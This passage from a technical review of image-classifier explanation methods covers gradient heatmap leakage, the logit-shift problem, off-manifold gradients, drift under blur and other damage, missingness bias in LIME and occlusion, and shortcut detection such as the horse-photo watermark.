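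Leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. It is unlikely to be left over from the random starting weights, because on the four ordinary image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

When the gradient highlights the null block, it is correctly measuring sensitivity, because a digit-like stroke drawn there would change the score. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object that a reader will take the highlighting to mean that the block itself supported the label, which is false.

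Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block for standard networks. For robust networks, only LRP on a ResNet still did. The occlusion result suggests that covering part of the null block changed the logit somewhat, even though zeroing the whole block almost never changed the predicted label. The change in the logit may have been tiny, since rescaling a heatmap for display can make small differences look large.

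### Robustness helps, but some kinds don't

Three years later, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, reproduced the leakage with Integrated Gradients and put a number on it. Their leakage score is the average overall size of the attributions in the null block, so lower is better. They also measured accuracy on pictures altered to fool the network:

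| Training method | Leakage score | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 0.00% |
| Standard, with softplus in place of ReLU | 3.533 | 0.02% |
| Standard, with a penalty on the Hessian | 4.258 | 0.00% |
| Standard, with a penalty on the gradient's size | 3.461 | 21.14% |
| Adversarial, with one-step attacks | 3.324 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, with many-step attacks | 2.313 | 28.05% |
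| The team's own penalty | 2.259 | 29.36% |

Softplus and the Hessian penalty both reduce curvature, which makes gradient maps more stable, but neither prevented leakage, so Yang and colleagues conclude that curvature isn't the cause. The gradient penalty made the network considerably more robust to adversarial attacks but left most of the leakage, so robustness alone isn't enough to remove it.

The score measures the size of the attributions in the null block, not their share of the whole map, so a network whose logits were all twice as large would score twice as high with an identical heatmap. This makes small differences in the table hard to interpret. It doesn't explain the gradient penalty's poor score, however, because that penalty shrinks gradients everywhere, which should have lowered the score even if the pattern stayed the same.

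### The theorem, with ten numbers

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, where each image is a row of $d$ blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, carries a signal whose sign is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Every other block contains only weak noise.

The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many ReLU units. Earlier work showed that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes its least certain correct answer as certain as possible for weights of a fixed total size. By the theorem, for at least one max-margin classifier, the gradient on every picture has the same nonzero size in each block of the first half and is zero in the second half.

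The smallest case in their experiments has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. A picture with label $+1$ might be

$$x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

and a picture with label $-1$ has a $-1$ somewhere in the first five places. Let $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. Up to a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

which equals $2s$ for $s$ between $-1$ and 1. Its sign is correct for every picture. But it depends only on the sum, so its gradient is a multiple of $(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0)$. One fifth of the gradient falls on the third number, which carries the label, and four fifths fall on numbers that are zero in this picture. The map correctly excludes the five places that never matter. Among the other five, it can't show which one mattered here.

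Another classifier labels the same pictures equally well:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

A number counts only if it is above 1/3 or below −1/3. In the picture above, only the third number meets this condition, so only that number has a nonzero gradient.

| | Sum classifier $f$ | Threshold classifier $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 100% | 100% |
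| Share of the gradient on the number that carries the label | 1/5 | all of it |
| Change to every number that is enough to cancel the score | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Lowering all five numbers by 0.2 brings their sum, and so the first classifier's score, to zero. Changes of that size in the four empty places don't affect the threshold classifier's score. Its score reaches zero when all five numbers are lowered by 0.4, because the third number then contributes 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the other four contribute −0.2 each.

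In this example, the sum classifier is fragile and its map is misleading for the same reason. Its output depends on parts of the picture that contain no evidence, so the map highlights those parts, and small changes to them add up.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to the threshold classifier, but couldn't prove it. They trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data. The standard networks' gradients were spread equally over the five places, while the gradients of networks trained to withstand changes of 0.35 fell on the place that carried the label.

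Gradient times input would give the right answer even for the sum classifier, because it multiplies the gradient by zero in the empty places. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would do the same. In BlockMNIST, the null block isn't empty, which may be why those methods highlighted it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that ordinary networks learn sums of this kind in a related setting. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, and each of the two labels covers several clusters. Gradient descent gives each hidden unit weights close to an average of the cluster centres, although a network could use a separate unit for each cluster. In $d$ dimensions, the resulting network fails under changes to the input of size around $\sqrt{d/k}$, while a network with separate units can withstand changes of around $\sqrt{d}$.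 With 100 clusters, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constant factors.

When Li and colleagues labelled the training data by cluster, the network learned the features separately and became robust without adversarial training. They did not study heatmaps, but the gradient of such a network is a weighted sum of its active units' weights. If those weights averaged the features of several clusters, every heatmap would include features from clusters other than the image's own.

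### What the probabilities don't fix

Gradient maps can also include irrelevant pixels because the classifier's probabilities don't fully determine its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the picture, $g(x)$, to the logit of every class. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

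so every probability stays the same for every picture. The logit gradient, however, becomes

$$\nabla (S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

and $g$ can be any function whatever, including one whose gradient draws a chosen picture.

Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and computes a "cat" logit of $x_1$ and a "dog" logit of $-x_1$. Neither logit depends on the second pixel, so the gradient for "cat" is (1, 0). Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to (1, 5). A map of the gradient now highlights the second pixel more than the first, although the second pixel still has no effect on any probability.

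Real networks are easy to alter in this way. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) did so with VGG19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier. The change strongly distorted Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits but did not affect those computed from the probabilities.

That points to the obvious remedy, the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

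Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and subtracts $\sum_k P_k \nabla g$ in the second. These changes cancel because the probabilities sum to one. If both pixels in the example have the value 0.5, the probability of "cat" is 0.73 and the gradient of its logarithm is (0.54, 0), with or without the added function.

The remedy has drawbacks. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a probability also reflects evidence against other classes, and that objection still applies. The gradient also nearly vanishes when the predicted probability is close to 1. At a "cat" probability of 99.99 percent, the 0.54 in the example shrinks to 0.0002, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then dominate the map. They also show that two networks with almost equal log-probabilities can have very different gradients. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x_i)$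 to the log-probability changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10.

The same freedom affects tests that hide pixels and record the change in a logit, because hiding a pixel changes $g$ too. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

However, the logit shift can't fully explain why gradients highlight irrelevant pixels. Shah and colleagues repeated DiffROAR with gradients of the training loss, which is minus the log-probability of a class, and standard ResNets still had negative scores when less than 30 percent of the pixels remained. Their theorem is also about loss gradients. The ten-number example has only one output, so there is no second logit to share a hidden function with, yet four fifths of the gradient still falls on irrelevant numbers.

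The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it places no direct limit on $g$. This doesn't explain why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest treating $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant, as the network's implicit estimate of how common picture $x$ is within class $c$. The logit gradient then points towards pictures that are more typical of the class according to this estimate. If the estimate roughly matches the real data, the gradient should follow the structure of real objects.

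To test this hypothesis, the researchers trained three versions of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The first had a penalty to bring the implicit estimate closer to the data, the second had a penalty to push it further away, and the third had a penalty on the size of its gradients. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the picture's average colour. Accuracy held up best for the first and third versions and worst for the second, as the hypothesis predicts.

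Those networks might keep their accuracy only because they tolerate damage better, so the team also used all the gradient maps to remove pixels from images given to the same standard network. Maps from the first and third versions again beat the standard network's own maps, which rules out tolerance as the explanation. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants faithful explanations, because a map computed from a different network can't show the standard network's particular reasons. Its success suggests that the test partly measures how well a map finds the object.

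The hypothesis does not explain why ordinary training should bring the implicit estimate close to the data at all, or why the simple gradient penalty produced better samples than the penalty designed to match the estimate to the data. When the team generated pictures by following each network's gradients, a separate classifier recognised 80 percent of those from the gradient-penalty version, 73 percent from the version trained to match the data, and 59 percent from the standard network.

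### Directions that lead away from real pictures

Realistic images occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. A standard classifier learns to classify images in this region, but its gradient also measures how its output responds to pixel changes that lead out of the region. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that robust classifiers have more meaningful gradients because they respond less to those changes.

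At any picture on the manifold, one can split the gradient into a part along the manifold, $\nabla_{\text{on}} f$, and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$. Adding a small random change $u$ alters the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. If $u$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$. Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$. As the noise becomes very small, it follows that

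$$\frac{\text{average squared change from off-manifold noise}}{\text{average squared change from all noise}} \;\to\; \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}$$

The left side compares the classifier's robustness off the manifold with its overall robustness. The right side is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, so a gradient lies close to the manifold exactly when the classifier is much more robust off the manifold than on it. For a two-pixel picture whose manifold runs along the first pixel, a gradient of (3, 4) makes the right side 16/25, or 0.64.

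The ten-number example fits this account if we take the line from −1 to 1 in the third place as the manifold. The ratio is 4/5 for the sum classifier and 0 for the threshold classifier. In BlockMNIST, no real picture has a digit in both blocks, so drawing digit strokes in the null block also moves the picture off the manifold.

A gradient can lie near the manifold and still highlight irrelevant pixels, since realistic changes to an irrelevant background stay on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide a picture into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier, one based on the exact process that generates the data, lie entirely on the signal.

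Robust training penalises the whole gradient equally in all directions, but the off-manifold part should shrink first. A classifier has to react to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, whereas it can usually stop reacting to changes off the manifold without losing accuracy.

Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern for several types of robust training. The team used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, to estimate the manifold's directions. They compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and found three regimes:

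| Regime | Response to changes off the manifold | Response to changes along it | Accuracy | Resemblance to the generator's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | strong | strong | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weak | strong | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | weak | weak | falls sharply | lower again |

More robustness is therefore not always better for the gradients. Beyond a certain point, the classifier stops responding to the evidence it needs.

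The resemblance score measures how similar two gradient images look, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A second experiment added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor, then compared how the networks reacted to noise on the digit and noise on the letter. The standard network reacted less to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. This is better evidence about what the networks use, because the experimenters knew which part of the image was irrelevant.

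Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Their split into signal and distractor also fails to separate the object from the background when the background predicts the label. For the network that recognises cows by the grass, the grass is part of the signal, so their theory gives no reason to expect a robust classifier's gradient to avoid it.

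### Evidence from newer networks

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) supports the idea that classifiers react strongly to changes that lead away from real pictures. The researchers started from random noise many times, each time changing it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 percent confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. For CLIP, which matches pictures with text, it was more than 135,000 of 150,528, using a strict similarity threshold instead of 90 percent confidence.

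Across 18 networks, those with better accuracy under attack accepted pictures in fewer directions. Even the most robust network had about 250 such directions, so robust training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The method finds only pictures it can reach from noise. Salvatore and colleagues also didn't test heatmaps, so their results are relevant to why off-manifold directions matter so much but don't show which pixels a particular gradient highlights.

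The link between robustness and orderly gradients also extends beyond the older networks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compared the edges in a picture with the edges in its gradient map for 38 models, including some that answer questions about pictures. Using only ten unlabelled pictures at a time, this comparison ranked about 84 percent of model pairs in the same order of robustness as tests with actual attacks did, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. For the question-answering models, agreement was 73 percent.

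Scrambling the positions of the gradient values greatly reduced the agreement, so their spatial pattern matters, not just their size. Wang and colleagues used gradients of the loss, which the logit shift can't alter. But a map can follow a picture's edges without marking the evidence for its label, as Guided Backprop's maps do. The team says there is still no general theory of why this alignment goes with robustness.

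DiffROAR and BlockMNIST have direct results only for fully connected networks and networks of filtering layers. For several transformer designs, Nishankar and colleagues found that the highest point of a plain gradient or Integrated Gradients map fell inside the object's box in 58 to 67 percent of pictures, compared with 61 percent for a random point. Scores were higher on MobileViT-v2, which combines attention with filtering layers. The near-random scores on the other designs could mean that the gradients leak or that the transformers use the background. Training the same transformers on BlockMNIST would help to distinguish these explanations.

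## How do blur, noise and hidden pixels bias an explanation?

Camera shake, missed focus and website compression damage photographs, which can unintentionally change the parts a heatmap highlights. LIME, SHAP, RISE and occlusion also damage the picture, by covering parts of it. In both cases the classifier receives pictures unlike those it learned from, and the heatmap may partly reflect the damage.

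### Heatmaps of blurred photographs

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, measured how much Grad-CAM maps change as image quality falls. Their main network was Inception v3, retrained on 13,395 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They blurred the photographs by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, over a width σ of up to 32 pixels. In one photograph labelled "fish", the highlighted area moved from the fish to a man.

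To measure drift, they compared the damaged picture's map, with pixel scores $b_i$, with the regular network's map of the clean picture, with scores $a_i$, using Pearson's correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that two heatmaps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation fell steadily as blur increased. It fell less for photographs with a colour cast, and it also fell for outdoor scenes as the team darkened them step by step from day to night. In pilot tests, snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, compression and sensor noise changed them a little, and changes in brightness or contrast hardly affected them.

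Retraining the network on damaged photographs, a common remedy for poor accuracy, helped it label blurred photographs, but its heatmaps still drifted. For wearable-camera photographs with a colour cast, retraining left accuracy about the same and made the heatmaps drift further.

### Training a network to restore the clean heatmap

Debiased-CAM makes the heatmap part of the training task:

1. Train a regular network on clean pictures, and compute its Grad-CAM map of each picture for the correct label.
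2. Damage the pictures, for example by blurring them.
3. Train a new network to give the damaged pictures the correct label and a Grad-CAM map close to the clean one.

The new network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \omega_M L_{\text{map}} + \omega_b L_{\text{damage}}$$

where $L_{\text{map}}$ is the mean squared difference between the two maps, and $L_{\text{damage}}$ is the error in an extra task, estimating how badly damaged the picture is. The two $\omega$ values set the weight of each part. The team built the Grad-CAM formula into the network as additional layers, so training can adjust the weights to change the map.

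This improved both the labels and the maps. On the wearable-camera photographs, the maps' correlation with the clean maps was up to 229 percent higher than the regular network's, while ordinary retraining raised it by less than 44 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then ran two user studies with ten photographs. In the first, 32 people marked the parts of a clear photograph that mattered most for its label. The regular network's maps of the blurred photographs matched these marks 21 to 44 percent as well as its maps of the clear photographs did. The Debiased-CAM maps reached 69 to 79 percent.

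In the second study, 155 people saw the blurred photograph first and had to identify it using a heatmap. When the blur was weak (σ = 16), they were wrong 18.2 percent of the time with the drifted map and 9.5 percent with the Debiased-CAM map. When the blur was strong (σ = 32), they were right about 80 percent of the time with either map, but still rated the Debiased-CAM map as more helpful.

The drop in errors is uncertain because map type's overall effect on correct answers had a p-value of 0.04, and the team had set a threshold of 0.001 to account for its many comparisons. The p-values for the differences in ratings were well below that threshold. The team had also picked photographs whose clean maps were good and whose drifted maps visibly highlighted the wrong things, so the studies show what happens in bad cases rather than typical ones.

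### Is the drifted map wrong?

Zhang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean similarity to the clean map, which is different from faithfulness to what the classifier does with the blurred picture. They acknowledge that the regular network's drifted maps "truly reflect the model reasoning" but object that the maps don't match what users expect.

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "fish" from four regions. Blur wipes out the fine texture of the scales but leaves the outline of the man holding the fish:

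| | Fish | Man | Water | Sky | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the clean picture | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Evidence in the blurred picture | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A map that matches the second row exactly has a correlation of only 0.37 with the clean map. A copy of the clean map would have a correlation of 1, although it wrongly presents the fish as the main evidence. Removing the fish from the blurred picture would lower the classifier's score only from 0.4 to 0.3, while removing the man would lower it to 0.1.

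However, the Debiased-CAM map is a real Grad-CAM map of a different network, not a copy, and that network also labels blurred pictures more accurately. If it has learned to recognise a blurred fish, then its map and the regular network's drifted map are each faithful to their own network, and the training repaired the classifier rather than the explanation.

The training may instead have taught the network to highlight the right place without relying on what is there. Each cell of Inception v3's last grid draws on a large part of the picture, so evidence from the man could end up in a cell that lies over the fish. Correlation with the clean picture's map can't show whether the network relies on the fish. A better test would be to cover the fish in the blurred pictures and run the new network again. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use this kind of training to make an unfair classifier's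 explanations look fair.

The better map depends on what the user wants to know. Someone trying to make out a blurred photograph will find a map that highlights the fish more useful. An engineer deciding whether the regular network can handle blurred photographs needs the drifted map, because it shows that the network has started to rely on the man.

### Ordinary damage and deliberate attacks on medical images

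Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared ordinary image damage (reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise) with attacks designed to change the heatmap. They trained four convolutional networks and four transformers on photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal scans, and tested ten explanation methods. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 on a 0–255 scale, and had to lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels while keeping the label the same.

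One of their measures, written $\rho$, allows for heat that moves only slightly. It averages each map over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels and rescales it to add up to 1. For two such maps $a$ and $b$, with average $m = (a+b)/2$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i \log_2\frac{a_i}{m_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \log_2\frac{b_i}{m_i}$$

Identical maps score 1. These are some of the averages for skin lesions:

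| Network and method | Attack | Reduced contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that also uses second derivatives, ViT is a common transformer, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. An almost invisible attack moved the Grad-CAM maps more than visible damage did, while visible damage moved the AttnLRP maps more than the attack did. A method's resistance to attacks therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on a badly compressed scan.

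The table doesn't show how much of the drift comes from the explanation method itself. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 91 to 77 percent and speckle lowered it to 73 percent, so the network's answer changed on many pictures, and its maps for those pictures should change too. Reduced contrast gives a cleaner comparison because it lowered accuracy by only one point. The Grad-CAM maps moved little when contrast was reduced, in line with the pilot tests by Zhang and colleagues.

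Repetto and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. But maps that spread their heat widely can easily reach high values of $\rho$. Without the smoothing step, a map of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its reverse, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), have a $\rho$ of 0.85. Plain gradient maps on ResNet-50 scored 0.75 under attack, but only 0.29 on the structural similarity index. SmoothGrad's maps could therefore have changed considerably despite scoring 0.77.

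### What black patches do to a prediction

An explanation method that hides part of a picture relies on the classifier treating that part as missing. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that classifiers often don't, and they called the resulting distortion missingness bias.

The experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. For ResNet-50, the team blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-S is a transformer that divides an image into patches of the same size and turns each patch into a list of numbers that also records its position. Its later layers accept any number of these lists, so the team could leave patches out altogether. This isn't possible with a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, because its filters slide over a complete grid and need a value at every pixel.

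ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling" when some of its squares were blacked out. These labels fit the pattern of black squares better than the animal. Across the whole collection of photographs, with half the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its labels changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new labels were unrelated to the original. ViT-S usually kept its label or switched to a related one such as "sea slug".

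Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself. ViT-S also did better than ResNet-50 when its squares were blacked out, though not as well as when they were left out. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 still showed a similar bias, which is understandable, since it had trained against small changes spread over the picture and not against large black squares.

### How the filling gets into LIME's scores

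A simple formula shows how a classifier's reaction to the filling ends up in the explanation. Let $z_i$ be 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Suppose each visible patch adds evidence $e_i$ to the class score, and each hidden patch lowers the score by $p_i$ because the filling disturbs the classifier:

$$f(z) = \sum_i e_i z_i - \sum_i p_i(1-z_i) = \sum_i (e_i + p_i)\,z_i - \sum_i p_i$$

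LIME fits a linear model to this function and reports $e_i + p_i$, the evidence plus the disturbance, for each patch. Occlusion and SHAP give the same number. The ranking is still correct if the disturbance is equal for all patches. Otherwise it can be wrong. For example, a background patch with no evidence and a disturbance of 0.5 outranks an object patch with evidence of 0.3 and no disturbance. This error is explanation bias, because running LIME on more versions of the picture with hidden patches measures the same sum more precisely but doesn't remove the disturbance. Filling the hidden patches differently changes every $p_i$ and can change the ranking, even though the classifier and the picture are the same.

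Jain and colleagues observed this effect when they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filling colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed hardly better than random ones. With ViT-S, the explanation was the same every time, but only because squares were left out instead of filled with a colour, so this consistency does not show that the method is faithful.

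They therefore removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the label changed. On ViT-S, the label changed fastest when the patches were ranked by the network's own LIME explanations, followed by those from a network of the same design trained from a different random start. Removing patches ranked by ResNet-50's explanations or at random had little effect. On ResNet-50, all four rankings, including the random one, changed the label about equally fast.

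The test also used black squares, which may have hidden any difference between good and bad maps, so it doesn't prove that LIME's maps of ResNet-50 were no better than random. The disagreement between colours is stronger evidence against the maps. When the team trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with half the squares blacked out, its LIME maps beat the others. But retraining has the same drawback here as in ROAR, because the maps explain the new network and not the old one.

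### Choosing what to put in the hole

Most simple fillings follow one formula, which Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write out for deletion tests. If the mask $M$ is 1 at hidden pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $r$ is a reference picture, the classifier receives

$$x' = x \odot (1-M) + r \odot M$$

The reference $r$ can be black, the average colour, or a blurred copy of the picture. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to draw heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion tests. Any reaction of the classifier to $r$ affects both what such an explainer learns and how well it appears to perform.

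Each filling rests on a different assumption about the picture:

| Filling | What remains or appears | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black | a dark shape with a sharp outline | black means "nothing here" |
| Average colour of the dataset | a flat shape with a visible outline | the average colour is evidence for no class |
| Average colour of the hidden region | the region's own colour | colour is not part of the evidence |
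| Blur | coarse colours and layout | the evidence is in the fine detail |
| Generated content | a plausible scene, perhaps with the object back in it | the generator's guess is a neutral replacement |
| Leaving patches out (transformers) | fewer patches | the network treats them as missing |

Black has no fixed meaning outside ordinary photographs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides and alters image regions to test which concepts a classifier uses. For satellite pictures, it had to set the fill values separately for each band of light, because the bands don't share a scale of 0 to 255.

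For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues found that filling hidden pixels with the average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel caused much the same bias as black. Blur caused less bias, but it also removed less information. The team could still roughly recognise photographs they had blurred completely. A small drop in the score after blurring may therefore mean either that the region doesn't matter or that enough of it survived. In *Hide and Seek*, a wide blur destroys structure but leaves the region's average colour largely intact, so the method also includes an edit that shifts only the colour.

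Filling hidden regions with generated content is meant to avoid both an unnatural patch and a half-visible object. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME with LaMa, an image generator that fills these regions to match their surroundings. In their example, a photograph of a "band-aid", LIME ranked the band-aid itself first with LaMa, but not with any of eight simple colour-based fillings.

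They also measured how far the altered pictures were from real ones by comparing Inception v3's internal responses to both. LIME's usual flat-colour filling scored 30.5 and LaMa 6.7, where 0 means no difference. An older generator, DeepFill, scored 56.5, so filling a region with generated content doesn't always produce a more realistic picture than filling it with a flat colour.

Filling the hidden region realistically can also cause errors. In one photograph, the mask didn't quite cover three rose hips, and LaMa used the leftover edges to paint them back in. The classifier stayed confident, which made the rose hips look unimportant. Extending the mask by 8 pixels on every side solved the problem. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text-guided generator to repaint the highlighted region as the classifier's second choice of label, and describes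 a related failure. When the generator repaints more than half the picture, it often just adds another object.

A wider mask doesn't help when the rest of the picture predicts the hidden content. One example is the classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. If LIME hides a patch of grass, a good generator fills the gap with more grass, so the score stays the same and the map shows the grass as unimportant. A black patch would have lowered the score. Using generated content therefore tends to understate the importance of any evidence that is predictable from its surroundings.

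Inpainting works best when the user can specify what should replace the hidden region. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that replace a lesion with realistic healthy tissue. If the classifier's diagnosis then changes, black squares can't be the cause, because the edited image has none.

### Correcting the output instead of the picture

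Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the filling alone and adjust the classifier's output. In their example, a transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover other parts of the scan and leave the tumour in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class $c$ on scans with hidden patches, $q_c$, and on complete scans, $p_c$:

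$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If the classifier chooses "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a fifth of the partly hidden ones, the result is 0.19. It is zero when the proportions don't change.

Their correction, MCal, replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$ and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. It learns the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ from pairs of complete and partly hidden scans, so that the corrected label for the partly hidden scan matches the original label for the complete one. On brain scans, MCal improved LIME and SHAP explanations on a test of whether the top-ranked patches alone preserve the classifier's confidence. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial and can be corrected without compute-heavy retraining.

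That conclusion is well supported for the overall skew towards "healthy", but less convincing for the ranking of patches. MCal receives only the logits, with no record of which patches are hidden. Suppose covering the tumour and covering a piece of background produce the same logits, the first because it removes evidence and the second because the black patch disturbs the classifier. MCal then corrects both by the same amount, and LIME still can't distinguish the tumour from the background.

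## Do explanations reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut?

A hospital that buys a classifier can't know every mark, colour or background that happened to go with a diagnosis in the training pictures. Heatmaps are meant to show when the classifier relies on one of these shortcuts, and they have exposed some real ones. They have done much worse in controlled tests, especially when the people looking at them had no particular shortcut in mind.

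### The tag in the corner of the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs often used to compare classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that both recognised its horses well. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small patches. On the same photograph, the LRP heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a small text tag gave the photograph's source.

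About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, but nobody had noticed. The collection's makers had gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion directly. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These tests don't depend on LRP, which matters because some versions of LRP give nearly the same map for every class.

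This shortcut was easy to find because the tag was small, visible, well away from the horse and obviously irrelevant. It also helped that the team could add or remove the tag without changing much else, and that they had a second classifier whose heatmap looked very different.

The neural network had a shortcut of its own, which was harder to spot. It accepts only square pictures, so the team had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The team had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. They found it with a method called SpRAy:

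1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group similar heatmaps.
3. Look at pictures from each group to work out what the classifier is using.

For the horse images, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in portrait images, tags in landscape images, and hurdles and other riding equipment. For the aeroplane images, unusually distinct groups led the team to examine the image borders, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy greatly reduces the number of heatmaps a person must inspect. But because it groups images by the position of the heat, it can miss a shortcut that doesn't change that position.

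### Planted shortcuts

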